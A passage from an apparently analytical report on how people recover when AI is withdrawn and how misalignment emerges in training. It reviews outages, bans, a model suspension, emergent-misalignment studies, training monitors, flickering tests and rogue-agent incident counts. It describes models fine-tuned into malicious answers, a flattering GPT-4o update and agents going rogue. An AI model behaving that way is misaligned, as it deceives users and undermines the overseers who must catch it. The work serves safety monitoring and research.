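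Partial outages also make recovery time harder to measure. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's programming interface had problems. Eadicicco reported for CNN that ChatGPT and the developer tools were recovering, but that OpenAI had warned full recovery could take hours.

AI services seem to take longer to repair than other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Incidents in generative AI services took 72% longer to mitigate on average than incidents in other services, though Microsoft's policy kept the actual times secret. One reason is that automatic monitors missed a larger share of the AI incidents. People, such as customers or engineers, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% of the others. Nearly half of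 the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may since have narrowed.

Some AI failures are hard for monitors to detect because the service keeps running. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, the model returned poor or inappropriate output, or its content filters malfunctioned. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents by rolling back to an earlier version of the software or its settings.

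OpenAI's best-known rollback followed a failure of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back on April 28. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI thus took about three days to notice the problem and decide what to do, and about one more to do it. The measure of users' recovery time is hard to apply here because the AI remained available throughout.

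### How traders and programmers coped

Stock market records are detailed enough to show what happens within minutes of an outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong's summary, *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading volume was roughly 10% below average during the outages. Volume fell more for companies that had released news that day, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

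A 10% fall is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old, and with only eight events, part of it could be coincidence. Even if the whole effect is real, we can learn little from it about recovery. Volume fell noticeably only about 30 minutes into an outage, so the shortest outage ended before the usual fall would have begun. An average outage of two hours left about 90 minutes to observe traders adjusting.

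Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a longer test. The country's data protection authority imposed it on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and it lasted about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using the activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users. The main measure was releases, which are versions of software that programmers publish for others to install.

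Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% normally made a release on a given day. The ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, on the first two business days. The estimated shortfall was 0.3 points over the next three business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers recovered quickly while the ban was still in force.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The 95% interval for the later period runs from a shortfall of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.5, which is consistent with anything from almost no recovery to a full one. The ban also had no significant effect on these users' total activity or on users who listed no organisation.

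If output did recover, it may have done so because people evaded the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the brief fall in releases probably reflects the time programmers spent getting around the block. In that case, the study measured how quickly people regained access to ChatGPT rather than how quickly they learned to work without it. If a government had withdrawn a model because it was dangerous, the same quick recovery would mean the withdrawal had failed.

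Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes to code. They argue that VPNs and rival AI tools are unlikely to have affected this result much.

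An average over four weeks cannot show whether people were recovering. A 50% fall for two of twenty working days, followed by a full recovery, would reduce average output by 5%. A constant 5% fall would give the same average with no recovery. To estimate k, researchers would need to report the effect for each day or week of the ban.

Studies of the ban also disagree about who suffered. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised productivity mainly for novices. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by Kreitmeir and Raschky, covered only the days around the start of the ban. They found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

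### The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5

The clearest case of a forced withdrawal came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26. The government lifted the ban on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

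*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. It followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned. The study estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

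These programmers showed no shortfall to recover from, probably because they had lost so little. During the suspension, about three quarters of the pull requests in Hua's main sample named Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69% on a standard programming test, compared with 80% for Fable 5. They had also had only three days to get used to Fable 5. The result suggests that people can replace a new model with its predecessor almost at once, but it does not show how they would manage without AI.

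These measures could also have missed small losses. In a sample of the pull requests, programmers merged their own 95% of the time, so acceptance mostly shows that they thought the work was finished. Hua had no reliable comparison group for the daily counts.

Usage did not return to its old level when the service resumed, either. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of the programmers' pull requests before the suspension but only 27% in the two weeks after it. Lost trust is not necessarily the reason, because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use the model until July 7 and released a new version of another Claude model on June 30. But if recovery were defined as usage returning to its old level, the disruption would have counted as ongoing even though the programmers were producing as much as ever.

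### What output figures leave out

A diary study shows how people might keep up their output for a few days without really recovering. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, mostly students, to stop using them for four working days. Participants postponed some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower-quality writing, and at least one had to reschedule work or work overtime. One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

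Some of this was real adaptation. Participants who had avoided bothering other people began to ask them for help, and two found that help more useful than the AI's. But postponing work helps only if the AI comes back, and people cannot work overtime indefinitely. A study of resilience should therefore record hours, unfinished work and quality along with output, just as the drone researchers tracked the controller's effort as well as the drone's path.

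How far output falls also depends on how long people expect the AI to be unavailable. Someone who thinks it will return within an hour may take a break instead of looking for a substitute. Their output falls to zero during the outage, but they can catch up the next morning. A long withdrawal might cause a smaller initial fall if everyone immediately starts looking for alternatives. To separate delayed work from lost work, researchers have to add up output during the outage and over the following days.

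### Why the cases don't form a trend

The events differ in so many ways that comparing their recovery times would reveal little about whether resilience is rising or falling.

| Event | Time without the AI | Advance warning | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ChatGPT outages, 2023 | 18 minutes to 4 hours | None | Other AI tools |
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | About 4 weeks | Very little | Other AI tools, and ChatGPT through a VPN |
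| Korean diary study | 4 working days | Yes | No language models |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, 2026 | 19 days | None | All other models |

Advance warning makes people look more resilient, because they can finish urgent work beforehand or, like the Korean student, stay out of the study. Switching to a rival company's model has the same effect. As more good models become available, outages at a single company may do less damage even if people become unable to work without any AI.

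Financial markets offer the largest number of repeated events. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) identifies 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic use outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a study described in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026). Records like these might show whether the initial fall in trading gets deeper from year to year. They would rarely show how people recover without AI, because the service usually returns first.

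Organisations could create better evidence with drills. A company might choose one team at random each quarter and block all its AI tools for a week without notice. The shocks would then be similar in size, warning and available substitutes, and a year of drills would supply the four events needed for one side of the comparison. Recovering from a drill would still be easier than recovering from a general withdrawal, because the team could ask colleagues who had AI for help. A company could estimate how much this help matters by occasionally blocking AI for a whole department.

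### Willingness to reverse

People also have to be willing to withdraw an AI system when they have reason to, and the technical speed of a withdrawal is weak evidence of that willingness. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o once it had decided to, and users of Fable 5 stopped using it within a day of the government's order. A provider could remain able to withdraw a system quickly for years while the decision to do so became steadily harder.

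In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after users protested. Restoring an outdated model does little harm, but users might protest just as strongly if a company withdrew an unsafe model that they liked. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, so resistance to a withdrawal is not necessarily permanent.

Anthropic objected to the withdrawal of its model Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but did not accept that a narrow method of bypassing safeguards justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It later reported that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The ban ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method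 in more than 99% of cases, so the ban's short duration doesn't show that commercial pressure overcame the government's caution.

The order still did damage. Within four days, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order gave other countries a reason not to build their future on American AI. When the government reversed the order, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. The suspended model was only three days old and had a close substitute. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had built into their work over several years would do far more damage.

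Clear rules might make decisions to withdraw a model easier to defend. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Without a standard, officials might withdraw a harmless model or be slow to withdraw a dangerous one, and observers would struggle to tell which mistake the officials had made.

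One way to measure willingness is to ask how likely a serious fault would have to be before those in charge withdrew the system. The political and commercial consequences of withdrawal could push this threshold above the level that dependence alone would justify. Regulators could ask companies to state their threshold in advance for several kinds of fault, then compare it with what the companies do when such a fault occurs. If companies require stronger evidence each year before withdrawing a system over equally harmful faults, their willingness is falling, even if a rollback still takes only a day.

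Falling willingness to withdraw AI would also distort the record of recovery times. People are most likely to withdraw AI where they can do without it, so deliberate withdrawals will tend to show quick recoveries. There may be no withdrawals to study where dependence is greatest. Accidental outages avoid this bias because nobody chooses them, but most end too soon to show how people would manage without AI for a month.

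## Abrupt changes in model behaviour during training

Researchers can repeat an AI training run as often as their budget allows, whereas outages and bans differ too much to form a trend. They can train many copies of a model from the same starting point, changing only one parameter between copies. They can also save the model every few steps, test each saved version (a checkpoint) and return to an earlier one. Training is the only part of AI where people can deliberately vary a control parameter across a range and see whether behaviour changes smoothly, jumps or fails to return to its earlier state.

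### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Most of the relevant experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

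Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues saw it after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) made the effect easier to study. It showed emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 32 billion in earlier work. The new training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, up from 67% in the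 earlier work.

A single "rank-1 adapter", a minimal add-on that pushes the model's internal activity in one direction, was enough to cause misalignment. Turner and colleagues found what they call a phase change, a short stretch of training in which the adapter learned the direction that causes misalignment. To find such a change, researchers look for a turn in the adapter's path. At each point in training, they compare the directions from its current position to its positions a few steps earlier and a few steps later. The cosine similarity of these directions is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line, because they are opposite, and +1 if it doubles back.

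### Was the change abrupt?

A sharp turn inside a model does not mean that its behaviour jumped. Betley and colleagues tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter model every 10 training steps. The copies trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, and their tendency to choose misaligned answers then rose steadily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment mostly grew smoothly as the model fitted its training data better.

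Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning-rate schedule to see whether some runs would end in a different solution. No run fitted the data equally well while producing a clearly better aligned model. This is only weak evidence against two coexisting stable states, because they tried this with one model and one dataset.

The way researchers count misaligned answers can also make a smooth change look abrupt. Many of these studies count an answer as misaligned if another AI model scores it below 30 out of 100. Suppose the average score falls evenly from 90 to 10, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The misaligned share stays below 3% for the first half of the decline, then climbs to 98% in the second. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or cut-offs.

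Researchers can also miss abrupt changes if they track only average loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a model may acquire many abilities abruptly but at different times, so that its average loss still falls smoothly. Finding those changes requires measuring each ability separately.

### An effect of answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether emergent misalignment could be reversed and then induced again. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, which at first looked like strong hysteresis.

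But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent one-way change had come mostly from the difference in length. They also saw a sharp internal turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment or recur in later phases.

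This casts some doubt on how easily misalignment can be undone in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) had found that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment. That may well be right, but anyone who relies on it should check that the harmless examples match the harmful ones in every other respect.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment itself, so "mirage" is too strong a word for it. There is also good evidence that it can have a specific internal cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the cause may differ between datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a model trained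 on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment increased. A monitor that tracks one direction could therefore miss misalignment that arises from different data.

### Signs that come first

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for behaviour that changes before a model turns malicious. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or mathematical examples with different amounts of bad content, and tested it every two steps. In the medical runs with bad content, the model began to make things up almost at once, and then to give malicious answers.

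It is unclear how much warning a rise in invented claims gives of malice. The study's abstract gives a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 training steps. The slides show invented claims rising from step 2 and malice from steps 14 to 16, a lead of only 12 to 14 steps. In mathematics, invented claims also rose but malice stayed near zero, so the rise would have been a false alarm.

Internal measurements have so far been better at detecting misalignment than at predicting it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far four models drifted along seven internal directions, including honesty and power-seeking. The monitor missed only 1.8% of the checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. But in 24 runs that crossed the 6% level, it raised the alarm before the crossing in four, at the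 same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, much as the drone method fails without a healthy machine for comparison.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that models fine-tuned on insecure code became 65% less consistent on average when playing a character. This drop might be worth tracking, but they compared finished models, so their comparison doesn't show whether it comes before the misalignment.

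### Losses that begin to move together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes a more general warning sign. Unlike a memorised answer, a new ability affects the model's losses on many related examples. While the model is still learning the ability, these losses should therefore start to rise and fall together, even if the average loss has not yet improved.

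The method records the loss on each of a fixed set of probe examples over a sliding window of training steps, then calculates how every pair varies together. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix give the strength of each separate pattern of joint movement. Their variance, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, is the warning signal. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for eigenvalues λ, estimates how many patterns matter. With four probe examples whose losses each have a variance of 1:

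| Correlation between each pair | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.43 | 1.2 |

Hennick and Corlouer validated the method in four settings, including emergent misalignment and grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Researchers already knew that a transition occurs in each setting, so the tests provide little evidence about how often the method gives false alarms. Losses could also move together while a model learns something gradually. The probes also have to include examples that the new behaviour affects. Algebra problems might reveal no change while a model learned to give dangerous medical advice.

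### Abrupt changes that need not slow down first

Hennick and Corlouer prove that their signal gives early warning of continuous transitions, because these involve critical slowing down. A simple case is

dx/dt = ax − x³.

While a is negative, x rests at zero and recovers from disturbances at the rate −a, which falls to zero as a rises to zero. When a becomes positive, x moves away from zero gradually, to a distance of √a, so the slowing recovery does not lead to a jump.

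In a discontinuous transition, the system moves from one valley to another that has become deeper, and neither valley has to flatten first. An example is

dx/dt = h + x − x³,

which has two stable states when h is between −0.385 and 0.385. Suppose the system starts in the lower state and h rises from −0.385. At h = 0 the valleys are equally deep, and the recovery rate has fallen only from 3 to 2. From then on, the other valley is deeper, and strong enough noise can carry the system into it with little prior slowing. If the noise is weak, the system stays put until its own valley disappears in a fold at h = 0.385, and recovery does slow to zero.

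But training is often noisy, since each step uses a small random batch of examples. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found coexisting states in simple networks, and noise eventually pushed the networks from one to the other. The logarithm of the waiting time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the size of each training step. By that rule, if escape typically took 100 steps, doubling the batch size would make it take 10,000, and someone watching the network might see no change in the meantime.

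Establishing which kind of transition has occurred takes careful work, and a sharp turn in one adapter is far from enough evidence. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), for example, controls for problem size, rules out a smooth change and only then checks whether the transition is continuous.

### Preference training that depends on the path

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) provides the most direct test of hysteresis. It used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The parameter β sets the balance between learning these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen trained fresh copies of three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1.

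Of the three models, only Mistral changed sharply. In the main series of runs, its score on logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at every other value tested, including 0.009. Near these values, repeating a run with a different random seed could flip the sign. LLaMA's logic score stayed negative throughout, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly. The logic score also rests on only three questions, so the evidence for a "phase transition" is weak.

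For the path test, Pollanen trained Mistral in two ways that ended at the same β, five times each:

| Path | Average logic score |
|---|---|
| 200 steps at β = 0.01 | +0.29 |
| 200 steps at β = 0.02, then 200 at β = 0.01 | −0.12 |

The outcome depended on the path, but that doesn't show that there are two stable states. The second path had twice as much training, which might have lowered the score by itself. A control group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have shown whether it did. The model may also have still been recovering when training stopped, just as slow relearning can look like lock-in among people who give up AI.

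It is unclear whether raising β strengthened or weakened the pressure towards the preferences. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure, but in the usual derivation it holds the model closer to the original. The mechanism Pollanen suggests, in which the pull towards the original may dominate at high β, fits the usual derivation better.

### From one model to a society that uses many

Most of these experiments also differ from the lake because they switch the model to bad data suddenly, and the following steps trace its path towards a new resting state. Training steps measure time, so they cannot serve as the control parameter. The share of bad examples in the training data would be a closer equivalent of phosphorus. Researchers could raise that share a little at a time, let the model settle at each level, then lower it again.

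Particular thresholds are unlikely to carry over to society, since they don't even carry over between models. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when they applied it to a larger model without recalibrating it. The lesson about answer length does apply to society. If a hospital's AI starts writing longer reports in the same month that reviewers begin to miss more errors, they may be missing more because the reports are longer, not because they have become less skilled or vigilant.

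Hennick and Corlouer's idea could also apply to institutions. A regulator might record weekly error rates at 100 hospitals and check whether they begin to rise and fall together. But a year of weekly records gives only 52 readings per hospital, compared with thousands from a training run. With so few readings, chance alone would raise the spectral heat capacity for independent hospitals from 0 to about 1.9, as much as a true correlation of 0.14 between every pair would. The regulator would need many years of data, or far fewer hospitals, to detect a weak correlation.

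The comparison fails most seriously on reversibility. A developer can restore a model exactly by reloading a checkpoint from before it went wrong, but its users have no equivalent way to recover the skills, staff and contracts they had before they adopted it. A new version also reaches users all at once, as the flattering update to GPT-4o did, so the time to look for warnings is before release.

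## Switching between aligned and misaligned behaviour as a warning signal

Training on bad examples can make a model permanently misaligned, but a trained model can also behave well in one run and badly in the next. Ecologists have studied a similar pattern in lakes, called flickering, in which random disturbances repeatedly push a system between two coexisting stable states before a lasting shift. If AI systems flickered between aligned and misaligned behaviour, brief lapses might warn people of a permanent change. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so even a stable model would lapse occasionally.

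### Flickering in lakes

Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2012), in *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition*, looked for flickering in Lake Erhai in China. They used the remains of diatoms, which are microscopic algae, to reconstruct which species had lived there. The mix of species shifted around 2001, and they concluded that it had flickered for 10 to 30 years beforehand. During that time the record became more variable and showed two weak peaks. Successive readings became less alike, which is the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts.

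Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, objected that the pattern may come from how the team processed its data. The team defended its work in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Wang et al. reply* (2013). Other evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the fish population of a whole lake. The number of plankton-eating fish briefly moved towards the alternative state a year before the final shift.

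Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, compared flickering with critical slowing down in a version of the lake model described earlier. They slowly raised the phosphorus input from 0.25 towards the fold at 0.66. With weak noise, the simulated lake showed the usual signs of slowing down and stayed clear until it was close to the fold. With noise five times as strong, the lake began jumping between the clear and murky states at an input of about 0.45, roughly halfway to the fold. Its variance had risen by then, but the correlation between successive readings had not clearly changed.

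Critical slowing down shows that the present state is weakening, whereas flickering shows that another state exists and that ordinary disturbances can already push the system into it. Flickering does not show that conditions are getting worse, since the lake also flickered when Dakos and colleagues held the phosphorus input constant and raised only the noise.

Flickering is also a useful warning only if people can survive the early episodes of misaligned behaviour. A week of murky water does little harm to a lake, but a single lapse by an AI agent that controls important equipment could cause permanent damage.

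### How to tell flickering from chance

Suppose each of a model's answers has a 5% chance of being bad, whatever came before. Its answers will switch between good and bad even though the model has only one state. The usual warning signs don't help here. For example, if the chance of a bad answer, p, rises gradually from 1% to 5%, the variance of individual answers, p(1 − p), grows almost fivefold without any tipping point.

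Runs of bad answers are more informative. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being bad, three bad answers in a row should occur about once in 8,000 triples (0.05³ = 1/8,000). If the overall rate is still 5% but half of all bad answers are followed by another, three in a row should occur about once in 80 triples. A sequence of 1,000 answers would be enough to tell these cases apart. About 50 of the answers would be bad, and the next answer would also be bad after two or three of those if the risk is independent, compared with about 25 if bad answers cluster.

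Two peaks in the distribution of scores would also suggest two states, unless researchers score answers one at a time. A model that either refuses a dangerous request or fully complies will produce two peaks even if each response is random. Counting the bad answers in blocks of, say, 100 is better. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being bad, a block will contain about five bad answers and almost never more than 20. If the model instead spent 90% of its time in a state with a 1% risk and the rest in a state with a 41% risk, the overall rate would still be 5%, but some blocks would contain about 41 bad answers. This method works only if each state lasts much longer than a block. Dakos and colleagues found that such distributions may be the best way to detect flickering, although strong noise also produced peaks for states that did not exist.

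Another test is whether each answer depends on the previous one, which requires something to carry the state forward. A model with fixed weights and no memory starts every conversation afresh, so it cannot flicker from one conversation to the next. A state could persist within a long conversation, in an agent's notes, in the weights of a model during training, or in a group of agents that copy one another's cheating.

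Hysteresis would be the strongest evidence. To test for it, researchers could raise the share of hostile messages in a conversation step by step until the model begins to behave badly, then lower it and see whether the bad behaviour persists. As in the proposed tests of human skill, they would have to wait at each level, in this case because old messages remain in the conversation.

### Conversations that tip

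Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a model's output will turn from good to bad. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), they derived a formula for a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight a language model gives each part of the earlier text.

The formula represents each piece of text as a vector, or list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. The head averages the vectors of the text so far, giving more weight to those whose dot product with the latest vector is larger. The next piece of output is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

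Let A be the prompt, B good content and D bad content, and suppose the output starts with B. After n pieces of good content, the average is proportional to

e^(A·B)·A + n·e^(B·B)·B.

Bad content takes over once this has a larger dot product with D than with B, which happens when n exceeds

n* = (A·B − A·D)·e^(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B)·e^(B·B)].

In the paper's example, the prompt gives good content (B) a lead of 0.196 over bad content (D), and each piece of good content reduces that lead by 0.074. The lead is gone after three pieces, so the output is three Bs followed by Ds. A prompt that contains A twice doubles the lead and delays the switch until after the sixth piece. Good content can reduce its own lead only if B·D is greater than B·B, which means that the bad vector points in roughly the same direction as the good one and is longer. Otherwise, good content sustains itself and the output never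 switches to bad content.

This tipping point occurs without flickering, because the prompt and the model's training determine it before the answer begins. Slow recovery would not precede it either, since the lead shrinks in equal steps and nothing restores it. Getting a warning would require monitoring the lead itself.

For whole conversations, the formula adds up the contributions of all the earlier text, and the forecast can change after every turn. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) tested it on six small models with questions such as "Are vaccines dangerous?" The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a 12-billion-parameter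 model and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. All seven were older models without the safety training that today's chatbots receive.

These scores overstate how well the formula forecasts. Under the papers' definitions, a forecast of immediate tipping and the observation that confirms it use the same comparison, made after the model has produced its first token, so the forecast can hardly fail. In a more independent check, another AI model judged whether whole sentences were good or bad. Its judgments matched the vector-based results in 16 of 18 cases, and both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat." But "bad" included off-topic and garbled sentences, which small models often produce anyway. For leading chatbots, Johnson and Huo show only that published reports of harmful answers are broadly consistent with the formula.

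Their largest dataset, 207,443 chatbot turns from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, comes closer to testing for a second state. Bad turns tended to follow other bad turns, as Johnson and Huo had predicted eleven months before the data came out. The correlation between successive chatbot turns was 0.09, compared with −0.07 when they shuffled the turns within each conversation.

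So behaviour did depend on the previous state, but the users may have caused this. The odds of a bad turn were 2.7 times as high if the user's last message had been bad. Someone who spends an hour discussing one delusion could get a cluster of bad replies even from a model with no second state. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send the same new messages after a good conversation and after a bad one, and see whether the difference in replies lasts.

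Johnson and Huo came closest to observing flickering in this work when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. On a question about the flat Earth, the 12-billion-parameter model went from fixed repetition to intermittent switching, then to noise. They classified these patterns according to which sentences resembled one another, not whether the sentences were good or bad.

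### A model fed its own output

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found genuine bifurcations in language models, though under unusual conditions. A model normally chooses one token, adds it to the text and continues. Jones instead fed back a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, which removed random choice from the loop. Each blend replaced the previous one, so the text did not grow. Jones then varied the temperature and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state.

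In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the loop could settle into repeating text or wander chaotically. Jones studied one of the smallest in detail. At one temperature, a stable loop that writes "is it" over and over disappears in a fold when the steering strength reaches 0.0628. Jones's figures imply that, just below the fold, a small deviation shrinks in each round of the loop by a fraction of about

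2√(123·d),

where d is the remaining distance to the fold in steering strength. That is 22% per round at a distance of 0.0001 and 7% at 0.00001, so this is the same square-root slowing as in the fold equation.

Just beyond a fold, the loop lingers where the stable state used to be. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long it would linger, and fixed each prediction before running the test. In 42 of 48 cases, the prediction was within one round of the observed time.

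Jones also proved that two stable loops can coexist under identical settings, one writing "is it" and the other "The existence". The starting point determines which one appears. Coexisting stable states are one requirement for flickering, but this system has no random noise to move it between them, and neither text is aligned or misaligned.

At a nearby setting, the text switched irregularly between paragraphs containing "The question" and paragraphs containing "The existence". The switching was chaos within a single attractor, so irregular switching can occur with neither random sampling nor a second stable state.

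Jones points out that ordinary generation, in which the model samples tokens and the text grows, is a different system. Jones tested for a connection between the two using 4,000 multiplication problems. The model's accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on problems whose prompts produced a chaotic loop, but that gap vanished after adjusting for problem difficulty. Chaos in the loop therefore did not help predict ordinary mistakes.

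### Why incident counts show no trend

Published incidents are the most visible record of misbehaviour by deployed systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents by October 16, 2026. Without the number of runs, this count cannot show whether the agents are becoming less reliable. Suppose a company finds 6 incidents in a million runs and later 12 in four million. The count has doubled, but the risk per run has halved. If use grew as fast as the world's capacity to run agents, a constant risk per run would produce 4.6 times as many incidents after a year.

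The dates can also mislead. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose two "critical" ones until months later. A chart by publication date would therefore show a surge in the autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would undercount recent months, because some incidents have not yet been discovered or disclosed.

Reporting rules also changed during this period. In September OpenAI published six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Better reporting can raise the number of recorded incidents even if the agents behave exactly as before.

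Combining results from successive versions of a model can also create false signs of flickering, because each version is a different system. Suppose three versions give bad answers 2%, 8% and 3% of the time, and each gives the same number of answers. The rate in the combined data rises and then falls, although no version has switched between states. Three bad answers in a row would also be 2.2 times as common as they would be at a constant average rate, which could look like persistence. Researchers therefore have to test each version separately for flickering.

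### Lapses that depend on the situation

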